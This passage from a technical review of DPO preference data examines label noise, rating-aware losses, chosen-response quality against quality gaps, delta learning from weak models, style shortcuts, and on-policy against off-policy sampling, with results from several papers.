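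Asking more people helps little if all the responses reflect the same values, as independently sampled ones mostly do. On average, only 15% of sets of four such responses contained one that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that reflected survival values. Zhang and colleagues raised these shares to 60% and 53% by asking a single model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. For the opening prompts in Community Alignment, three of the four responses came from this method and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response.

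To measure the effect on DPO, they used prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge label which response better expressed a given value. The table shows how often the same judge preferred the trained Llama-3.1-8B over the original model. A result near 50% means training had little effect.

| Target values | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
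|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The same judge rated the responses in all three columns, so the difference comes from the responses. The judge's accuracy on 120 hand-labelled pairs was 85.8% for the first dimension and 78.3% for the second. Because it both labelled the training data and scored the results, the win rates measure how well the model learned the judge's standard, and people might see a smaller change. The experiment supports Community Alignment's method of generating responses, but it doesn't test the human labels.

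*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) did train on those labels, using the English part of the dataset. After ordinary DPO, Llama-3.2-1B separated chosen from rejected responses less well for annotators from education groups with little data. Large groups dominate the average over all comparisons, so the average did not show this difference.

### How a wrong label acts in the loss

Suppose a pair is mislabelled but resembles many correctly labelled pairs. As the policy learns the general pattern, it moves against this label, and the pair's margin Δ may reach −30. With β = 0.1, the pair then has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times the 0.047 of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of +30.

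Random labelling errors mainly weaken the training signal. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so flipping 10% of the labels cuts the average useful gradient to 80% of its size, and flipping 30% cuts it to 40%. When noise dominates, estimating the gradient as precisely as with clean data would take about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10% flipped and about six times as many at 30%. This calculation describes the first updates and doesn't predict benchmark scores.

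Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, a standard remedy for doubtful labels. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

Differentiating the smoothed loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−βΔ) − ε, so smoothing subtracts ε from every weight. With ε = 0.1, the weight reaches zero where σ(βΔ) = 0.9, a margin of 22 at β = 0.1. Above that, training on the pair reduces its margin. At a margin of 30, the loss is 0.349 with smoothing and 0.049 without it.

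In MixDPO, a different remedy, Imai and colleagues treat β as a random quantity that reflects how strongly people hold their preferences. They minimise −log of the average of σ(βΔ) over β's distribution, which training can adjust. The table compares how strongly one pair pushes its margin upwards under each loss (the slope with its sign reversed). The MixDPO values use a gamma distribution with the paper's starting parameters, shape 2 and rate 16.7.

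| Loss | Δ = −30 | Δ = 0 | Δ = +30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| cDPO, β = 0.1, ε = 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| MixDPO, gamma distribution | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.004 |

cDPO barely reduces the influence of a pair that the policy orders against its label. Its main benefit is that it limits how far any one label can eventually move the policy. MixDPO does reduce the influence of such a pair, but it can't tell a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn.

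Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved overall performance by 11.2 points over DPO with Pythia-2.8B. However, they tuned the two methods unequally, testing DPO with a single β of 0.1 and MixDPO with two kinds of distribution and three learning rates for the distributions' parameters.

Smoothing also doesn't recover the result of training on clean labels. Averaged over many similar pairs, flipping 10% of the labels has the same effect on the ordinary loss as smoothing with ε = 0.1. Applying cDPO to data that already contain those flips lowers the best βΔ from 2.2 to 1.5, which makes the policy more conservative. Neither remedy corrects a bias such as a judge's preference for length, because the wrong labels then follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Removing suspect pairs can work better if the model that checks the labels doesn't share the bias, as in the filtering experiments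 by Djuhera and colleagues.

### Using the size of the difference

The standard DPO loss does not account for the size of a score gap, and reducing several people's votes to one winner loses similar information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes that training then rewards a decisive choice equally whether raters largely agreed or were almost evenly split.

Viano and colleagues put the difference in ratings, g, back into the loss. They add the rating to the reward in the RLHF objective and repeat the DPO derivation, which gives Ratings DPO (RDPO):

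$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right).$$

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. With β = β₁ = 0.1, a pair with a rating gap of 3 starts with a weight of 0.95, which falls to one half only when the margin reaches 30. A pair with a gap of 0.5 starts with a weight of 0.62, which falls to one half at a margin of 5. The policy therefore learns to separate responses further when their ratings differ more.

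RDPO makes no assumption about how rating errors are distributed, but its guarantee depends on their size. Viano and colleagues define rating error as the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap. If β₁ suits this error, the bound on RDPO's shortfall from the best policy depends on the smaller of the rating error and DPO's own estimation error. A developer knows neither error, so in practice β₁ needs tuning.

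A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a separate penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\frac{(g-\beta\Delta)^2}{2V}.$$

ML-RDPO assumes that rating gaps equal the true reward gaps plus normally distributed noise with variance V, and that errors in the ratings are independent of errors in the preference labels. With the paper's preferred V of 1/100, the penalty dominates the loss. For a gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the best margin is very close to 20, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening the margin. Pairs without ratings can still be used by leaving out the penalty. With ratings for only half of UltraFeedback, ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B.

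Viano and colleagues tested the methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. RDPO ranked first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. β₁ made a large difference. Zephyr-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval was 23.4% with β₁ = 1/10, 17.8% with 1/40 and 11.7% with 1, compared with 15.1% for the SFT model. The best β₁ for SmolLM2-1.7B was 0.005, one-twentieth of the best value for Zephyr.

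At β₁ = 1, the ratings have little effect and RDPO is close to ordinary DPO, yet training left Zephyr worse than before. The shared settings (β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶) may have suited the DPO baseline badly on this model, which would make the gain from ratings look larger than it is.

To test robustness, Viano and colleagues swapped the two responses' scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With β₁ = 1/40, RDPO's performance on Llama-3.1-8B fell quickly, while with β₁ = 1/10 it hardly changed. But the preference labels stayed correct, so a swapped rating mostly reduced a pair's weight rather than reversing its update. In UltraFeedback, the labels come from the same scores as the ratings, so an error large enough to reverse the order of the scores would reverse the label too. This shared source also breaks ML-RDPO's assumption of independent errors.

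## Does the quality of the chosen response matter more than the gap?

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on better chosen responses or on a clearer difference in quality between the two responses in each pair. Pan and colleagues hold that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* holds that the difference can be enough to improve a model, even when both responses are worse than what it already writes. Both positions rest mainly on experiments with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8B Tülu 3 model before DPO.

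### What the optimum depends on

Pan and colleagues work out which policy minimises the DPO loss without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Write π_w for the distribution that the chosen responses come from and π_l for that of the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent given the prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

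A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 everywhere and the policy stays the same as the reference model.

Pan and colleagues conclude from this formula that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, but the formula sets no such limit in general. The limit clearly holds in one special case. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_ref cancels and the best policy is π_w, the distribution that produced the chosen responses. For a case where the limit does not hold, suppose that responses to some prompt are excellent, fair or poor, and that both sources of training data are worse than the model in training.

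| | Excellent | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before DPO (π_ref) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Source of chosen responses (π_w) | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Source of rejected responses (π_l) | 1% | 39% | 60% |
| Ratio π_w/π_l | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 6.7% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The chosen responses are rarely excellent, but they are excellent five times as often as the rejected ones, and the formula used to argue for the importance of chosen quality depends only on that ratio. The formula is therefore also consistent with delta learning.

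It also suggests why better chosen responses should help more than worse rejected ones. Increasing the share of chosen responses that are excellent from 5% to 30% raises the ratio for excellent responses from 5 to 30, while replacing fair rejected responses with poor ones doesn't change that ratio.

### Changing one response at a time

To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five responses per prompt from various sources and ranked them with a 27B reward model. For 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the best. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5%, while the SFT checkpoint scored 12.7%. When they instead kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

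Improving the chosen response against a fixed rejected one also widens the gap, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets. The last two in the table recombine the chosen and rejected responses of the others.

| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large gap, better chosen | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
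| B: large gap, worse chosen | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| C: small gap, better chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| D: small gap, worse chosen | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| A's chosen with C's rejected | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| C's chosen with D's rejected | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

At nearly equal gaps, better chosen responses added 8.7 points (A against B) and 7.1 points (C against D). Pan and colleagues also compare A with C to show the effect of the gap at constant chosen quality, and report 4.6 points, but the chosen responses differ in average score (−2.98 and −3.56). Moving from C to the fifth dataset changes only the chosen responses and adds 3.2 points. Moving from there to A changes only the rejected responses and adds the remaining 1.4. Most of the 4.6 points therefore came with the better chosen responses, which makes the case for chosen quality stronger than the paper's comparison suggests.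 Pairing C's chosen responses with worse rejected ones added only 0.8 points, although the gap more than tripled.

The measure of quality is the weak point, because one reward model ranked all the responses and "better" means only that it scored them higher. If that model and AlpacaEval's judge favour the same features, choosing responses by the model's scores would raise the win rate whether or not the responses were better in other ways. Pan and colleagues reply that selecting responses with the reward model gave better DPO results than selecting them with an LLM judge. At an equal gap, higher-quality chosen responses still improved scores on fixed tests, but by less: 1.4 to 3.0 points on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), 1.9 to 3.1 on IFEval and 0.7 to 2.8 on GSM8K.

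Training also used the same learning rate, β and number of epochs for every dataset. Results were averaged over three seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of seven or eight points, but tuning these settings separately for each dataset might have narrowed the differences.

### Learning from two weak models

In its simplest experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* uses the number of bold section headings in place of quality. When asked to include these headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

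No training response had more than three headings, but the trained model put nearly every word in bold. DPO had taught it to use more formatting, and nothing in the pairs indicated how much was too much. The result also shows a limit of one of Pan and colleagues' theorems, that DPO cannot change the probability of a response the dataset doesn't cover. The theorem holds if training can adjust each response separately, but responses in a neural network share parameters, so the model generalises to responses it has never seen. This generalisation can make those responses better or worse.

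The next experiment used real differences in quality. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public chatbot ranking. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. A stricter test trained the 8B model with its own responses as chosen and the 3B model's as rejected, so no chosen response could be better than what the 8B model already wrote. This training raised its average by 0.4 points, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it by 0.7.

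These gains are small, perhaps because both students had already been through preference training. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had not, gained more. The researchers applied delta learning to the Tülu 3 prompts, with a small model writing the chosen responses and an even smaller model from the same family writing the rejected ones. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
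|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 mixture, judged by GPT-4o | A pool of mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs matched the Tülu 3 mixture, whose GPT-4o ratings cost about $10,000. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average in the small-model data and 4.44 in the mixture. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the pairs with its judgements gave a similar average score of 62.9.

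However, a model that is weak on average can still be strong at some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the student's 31.2. DPO added an average of 8.1 points on the seven benchmarks where Qwen was ahead of the student, and 2.6 on the four where it was behind. Part of the overall gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher.

The benchmarks where the teacher was clearly worse are better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 on IFEval, but its pairs raised the student from 71.3 to 78.6. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 on GSM8K, and its pairs raised the student from 76.0 to 79.8.

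### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response?

To test how the size of the gap affects performance, the researchers made datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. They measured each dataset's gap as the difference between the two models' average GPT-4o scores. Performance after DPO rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off.

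Another comparison used the best dataset for each model that wrote chosen responses. With DPO, responses from the 1.5B model helped least, and once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, further improvement added little. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and the gain kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

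Two datasets made the student worse even though their chosen responses came from the 72B model, the strongest of the seven. Their rejected responses came from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. The researchers suggest that this fall is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good answers.

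A larger model can be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses, was easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, which wrote the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the student's average score for resisting such attacks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 mixture also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts the two datasets share may be partly responsible.

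### Why the difference between two bad teachers can be useful

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also proves a version of its claim for logistic regression. Each input x is a random point in d dimensions, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls. A unit vector θ* perpendicular to the plane represents perfect knowledge. A model is another vector θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*, with 50% accuracy when they are perpendicular.

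Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label the same inputs. Training raises the student's probability of θ_c's label and lowers its probability of θ_r's, so the two effects cancel where the teachers agree. If both teachers are scaled to length 1, the student's average update over inputs is in the direction θ_c − θ_r. This direction has a positive component along θ* if θ_c is the more accurate teacher, no matter how inaccurate both teachers are.

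The rest of the direction is error. With α for the cosine of each model's angle to θ*, and α₀ for the student's, training initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle ,$$

where e₀, e_c and e_r are the parts of the three models at right angles to θ*. The left side is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student gets better. The right side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own errors. In many dimensions, random errors hardly ever do. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

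The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a big one. In this example, if the three models' errors are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Continuing to train lowers it towards 57%, below both teachers, because the accumulated error outweighs what the student had already learned.

Teachers that share most of their errors work better, because shared errors cancel in the difference between the two. With a correlation of 0.9 between the teachers' errors, the best accuracy rises to about 81.6%. This may be one reason to take both models from the same family. But any other difference between the models, including style, doesn't cancel.

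### Pairs that give themselves away

Curci and colleagues argue that style is a serious problem when all pairs come from the same two models. Take some feature of a response that has nothing to do with its quality, such as bullet points. Suppose the larger model uses it in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who sees only this feature can guess which response is the chosen one, tossing a coin when both responses have it or neither does. If the two models write independently, the best such guess is right with probability

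$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert .$$

Suppose the larger model, which writes the chosen responses, uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the smaller model, which writes the rejected ones, uses them in 30%. Only the chosen response has bullet points in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7). In another 38%, both responses have them or neither does, and a coin toss picks the chosen one half the time. Guessing from bullet points alone therefore identifies the chosen response in 75% of pairs. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this figure if the two models keep using bullet points at the same rates.

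An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of mathematics answers and 10% of coding answers, and the smaller model does the opposite. If the two tasks are equally common, each model uses bullet points half the time, and Acc_f is 50% overall. But Acc_f is 90% within each task, and a language model can easily distinguish the two tasks.

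With a pool of generators, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so the differences in style tend to cancel out. This assumes that the judge labelling the responses ignores style. If the judge prefers bullet points, they will appear more often in the chosen responses, and the trained model can again learn to use them as a shortcut.

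Curci and colleagues compared the original, judged data for OLMo 2 1B with new responses from five fixed pairs of models. The "nine generators" column shows a third method, described below. Scores are changes in the average over four benchmarks for OLMo 2 and seven for the others.

| Model trained | Original data | One fixed pair (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
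| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

During training, the policies' accuracy at ordering the pairs was about 27 percentage points higher on the single-pair data than on the original data. Their benchmark scores didn't improve to match, which suggests that they had learned an easier cue than quality. Length was an obvious one in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, where the chosen response was longer in 81 to 87% of cases. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such bias and did slightly better on average, but they still did much worse than the original data for every student except Mistral.

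Curci and colleagues then gave a simple classifier eleven formatting features of GSM8K answers, excluding length. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair, picked as an extreme case.

This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that it caused the poor results, since nobody removed the style differences and retrained. Curci and colleagues tried an indirect test. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew each chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. This made up 16 to 39% of the shortfall relative to the original data for three models, and none of it for Mistral.

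Even that gain may not come entirely from diversity, because the labels were also based on benchmark scores instead of model size. A smaller variation, which mixed the models from the earlier pairs and kept the size rule, changed the averages by −0.04 to +0.39 points compared with single pairs. In that variation, however, a model that wrote chosen responses never wrote rejected ones, so its style still revealed the label.

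### What Olmo 3 did with the idea

Olmo 3 used delta learning alongside judged pairs. According to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, its developers ended up putting weak models into the pool that the judge rated, taking the worst response as the rejected one, and adding pairs from the size rule. The developers of SmolLM3 arrived at a similar mixture. Curci and colleagues report that in Olmo 3's experiments, judged pairs and delta pairs complemented each other and neither was strictly better.

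That fits both sets of findings. Weak models in the pool guarantee a clear gap, which a pool of uniformly strong models may not provide. Judged pairs from many generators make it harder for the policy to rely on patterns specific to one model. Geng and Lambert give no scores for the separate steps, so each step's contribution is unclear.

The usefulness of a set of preference pairs also depends on the model being trained. One SFT checkpoint scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after it, so developers should compare SFT checkpoints after a DPO run as well as before.

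### Filtering by gap or difficulty

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering out pairs with small gaps helps, as it should if a minimum gap is necessary. Pan and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, *RS-DPO* and *Mixed Preference Optimization*, in favour of large gaps, and two others, *Enhancing Alignment Using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024) and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), in favour of moderate ones. Moderate gaps also gave He and colleagues their best results, and Djuhera and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered scores on HelpSteer3.

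Some of this disagreement probably comes from two different meanings of "a larger gap". Pan and colleagues mostly varied the responses to the same prompts, whereas a filter discards prompts and so changes which ones the model trains on. Prompts on which some models do very well and others very badly are not a random sample, and may include many that a capable student already answers well and would learn little from. So even if worse rejected responses do no harm for a given prompt, it doesn't follow that a developer should keep only the prompts with the largest gaps.

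SelectiveDPO and CompassDPO drop or weaken pairs based on difficulty, which differs from the gap because it depends on the student as well as the pair. A pair can be hard because the responses are nearly equal, because the distinction is beyond the student, or because the label is wrong. A gap filter removes pairs with nearly equal responses but misses a wrong label if the judge was confidently wrong. A difficulty filter may catch that wrong label, but it also removes hard pairs with correct labels.

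Huang and Goyal's DCRM score divides the difference in quality between two responses by the total difference between them. Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 2, an edit distance of 200 tokens and a log-probability difference of 50. Its DCRM is 0.0015. A second pair has a reward gap of only 1, but an edit distance of 80 tokens and a log-probability difference of 20. It scores 0.0023 and is the better choice by this measure, because quality is likely to account for more of the difference between its responses.

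DCRM addresses part of the problem that Curci and colleagues describe, but it measures each pair separately, so it can miss shortcuts that are only visible across the whole dataset. For example, a marker of a few characters before the final answer adds only a few edits to a pair, but it predicts every label if the larger model always writes it and the smaller one never does.

### Which findings conflict?

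There is little disagreement that DPO needs some gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO learns nothing from two identical distributions, and the smallest average gap in the six datasets they built to separate quality from the gap was 1.34 reward points. Their finding that the gap adds little applies once the gap is reasonably large, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also found a plateau at reasonably large gaps. The two papers measure the gap on scales that cannot be converted, so their thresholds cannot be compared.

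The disagreement about chosen quality may also be smaller than it looks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that better chosen responses help until they are as good as the student's own. Many UltraFeedback responses come from 2023 models that were probably weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so much of the quality range that Pan and colleagues tested may lie below that point. Their reward model's scores for the student's responses would settle this, but they don't report them.

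The two papers also emphasise different measures. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, one of eleven benchmarks in the other paper's average. A ten-point change on AlpacaEval 2 moves that average by only 0.9 points, so a plateau in the average could hide a considerable change in chat quality.

Results conflict on whether pairs from two fixed models can replace judged data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that training OLMo 2 7B SFT to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B responses over 1.5B responses raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the 54.8 from its original preference data. Curci and colleagues found no comparable result with OLMo 2 1B SFT or any other student in the table, but they did not test that Qwen pair, and their students were mostly smaller.

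Tuning may account for some of the difference. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* searched learning rate, β and dataset size for each dataset, then took the best of five seeds for the best configuration. It describes choosing settings on a separate benchmark or validation set only for its smaller experiments. Curci and colleagues fixed the number of updates and chose their settings on separate benchmarks. Their approach is less likely to inflate the result, but also less likely to find the best run.

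The strength of the rejected responses could matter too. In three of the five pairs used on OLMo 2 1B SFT, the model that wrote the rejected responses was much better than the student at GSM8K. Those three pairs lowered the student's average by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while the two with rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B raised it by 0.5 to 0.7. This resembles the damage from pairing Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B model. But Qwen2 1.5B, a student of similar strength on GSM8K, gained most from the OLMo 2 pairs, so the strength of the rejected responses can't be the whole explanation. Training both OLMo 2 students on both papers' pairs, with the same search for settings, would show whether the student, the generators or the tuning is responsible.

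Until then, a developer who wants to avoid paying for a judge can check the pairs before training on them. The chosen responses should be at least roughly as good as the student's own. The rejected responses should be clearly worse than the chosen ones and preferably no better than the student's. Within each type of task, a classifier given only length and formatting should do little better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. If it does much better, the developer can generate responses with more models and include responses from the same models among both the chosen and the rejected.

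## Should the responses come from the model being trained?

Pairs from other models are convenient because a developer can build them once and use them to train any number of models. But DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of only the responses in the dataset. If the model being trained would almost never write anything like them, training on them may do little to improve the responses it does write.

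Suppose a model answers 99% of mathematics prompts with a short answer, right or wrong, and 1% with a long derivation. It is then trained on a stronger model's responses, in pairs that compare a good derivation with a flawed one. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between the two responses in a pair, so it can fall almost to zero without making the short answers right more often. The short answers improve only if what the model learns about derivations generalises to them. If the model being trained writes both responses, about 98% of the pairs compare two short answers, and many of the rejected ones are mistakes that the model makes in practice.

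Developers can get their responses in three ways:

- **Fixed off-policy data.** Other models or people write the responses before training. UltraFeedback and HH are examples.
- **One round of sampling.** The starting model writes the responses, and the developer then trains on them as a fixed dataset. The data are on-policy at the first update and become less so as the policy moves.
- **Repeated sampling.** Iterative DPO alternates between sampling a large set of responses and training on it. Fully online DPO samples new responses throughout training, as in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024).

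### Iterative DPO, step by step

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model or an LLM judge.
3. Turn the scores into pairs, for example by taking the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Choose the reference model for the next round, and return to step 1.

For the first step, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) collected new samples from the reference model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) recommends sampling from the current policy instead, because the reference model may rarely produce the best responses.

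The choice in the last step changes what the rounds add up to. Suppose every round reaches the minimum of its loss for a reward r. The first round turns the starting model π₀ into a policy proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). If this policy becomes the new reference model, the second round multiplies by the same factor again, and after K rounds

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

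Three rounds with β = 0.1 therefore have the same optimal policy as one run with β = 0.033. If the reference model stays at π₀, every round has the same optimal policy, and later rounds only bring the model closer to it. In practice, training rounds stop well short of the minimum, so the factor of K is not exact, but keeping the original reference model is the more cautious choice. A developer who resets it should keep measuring the KL divergence from π₀, because the divergence from the latest reference model restarts at zero each round.

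### How much does fresh data help?

The early experiments date from 2024 and used small models. Tajwar and colleagues built tasks in which response length determined the reward, so they could check the result exactly. In one task, shorter responses always earned a higher reward, so the ideal response was empty. Offline and on-policy DPO both reduced the average length to 1.0, but offline DPO took 1.3 hours on one GPU, while on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours.

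In a harder version, the preference data had a very different length distribution from the model's own responses. Offline DPO stopped at an average length of 11.8, with wide variation, while on-policy DPO reached zero. When the best length was close to that of the model's existing responses, the source of the responses made little difference.

The timings make on-policy training look faster than it would be with longer responses, because sampling is very quick when a model learns to write almost nothing. With responses of several hundred tokens, sampling would take up much more of the run.

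Tajwar and colleagues also tested the effect of training on older samples, using PPO. They kept the batch for each update at 64 and varied the number of responses sampled at a time from 64 to 256. With 256, the last of the four updates uses responses sampled three updates earlier. Sampling fewer responses more often sped up learning when the reward favoured short responses, but made no clear difference when it favoured average-length ones.

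The effect of using each sample for several updates depended on the method. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it limits the influence of responses that the current policy has moved away from. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples has no such limit, and it did better with a second update but worse with many. The standard DPO loss also has no such limit, so a few updates per sample are probably safer than many.

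### Online and offline training at the same distance

An online run may look better simply because it moves further from the SFT model. To rule this out, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. The experiments used the IPO loss, which aims for a fixed margin, on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline runs trained directly on a preference dataset. The online runs trained on samples from the policy, labelled by a preference model trained on the same dataset, so they had no additional human judgements to learn from.

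A separate "golden" preference model measured the results. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons with a fixed baseline, and their best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four tasks. The lead was larger for summarisation and helpfulness. Tuning can't explain the online policies' advantage, since the offline results came from a sweep over settings and the online runs used one fixed configuration. However, online training uses more compute, which matching KL divergence does not control for.

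Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the offline data's narrower coverage nor its lower-quality responses explained it convincingly, and using larger policies did not close it. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at identifying which of two responses was preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Mahadik and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on preference pairs is a poor predictor of benchmark scores for larger models.

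Offline training did reliably improve when the dataset was generated with a model close to the starting policy. Sampling responses once, before training, can therefore provide some of the benefit of online training.

### When the model's own responses are too weak

On-policy sampling can only find good responses that the model already writes sometimes. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested when that becomes a problem. They trained five models for two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The responses came from either the dataset (off-policy) or the current model (on-policy), in every order. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

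| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
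| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama gained three times as much from one round of on-policy data as from off-policy data, and two on-policy rounds gave the best result. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from off-policy data as from on-policy data in the first round, but once it had trained on off-policy pairs, it gained four times as much from on-policy data as from more off-policy data. For the three weakest models, off-policy data were better from every starting point, although some of the differences were well under a point.

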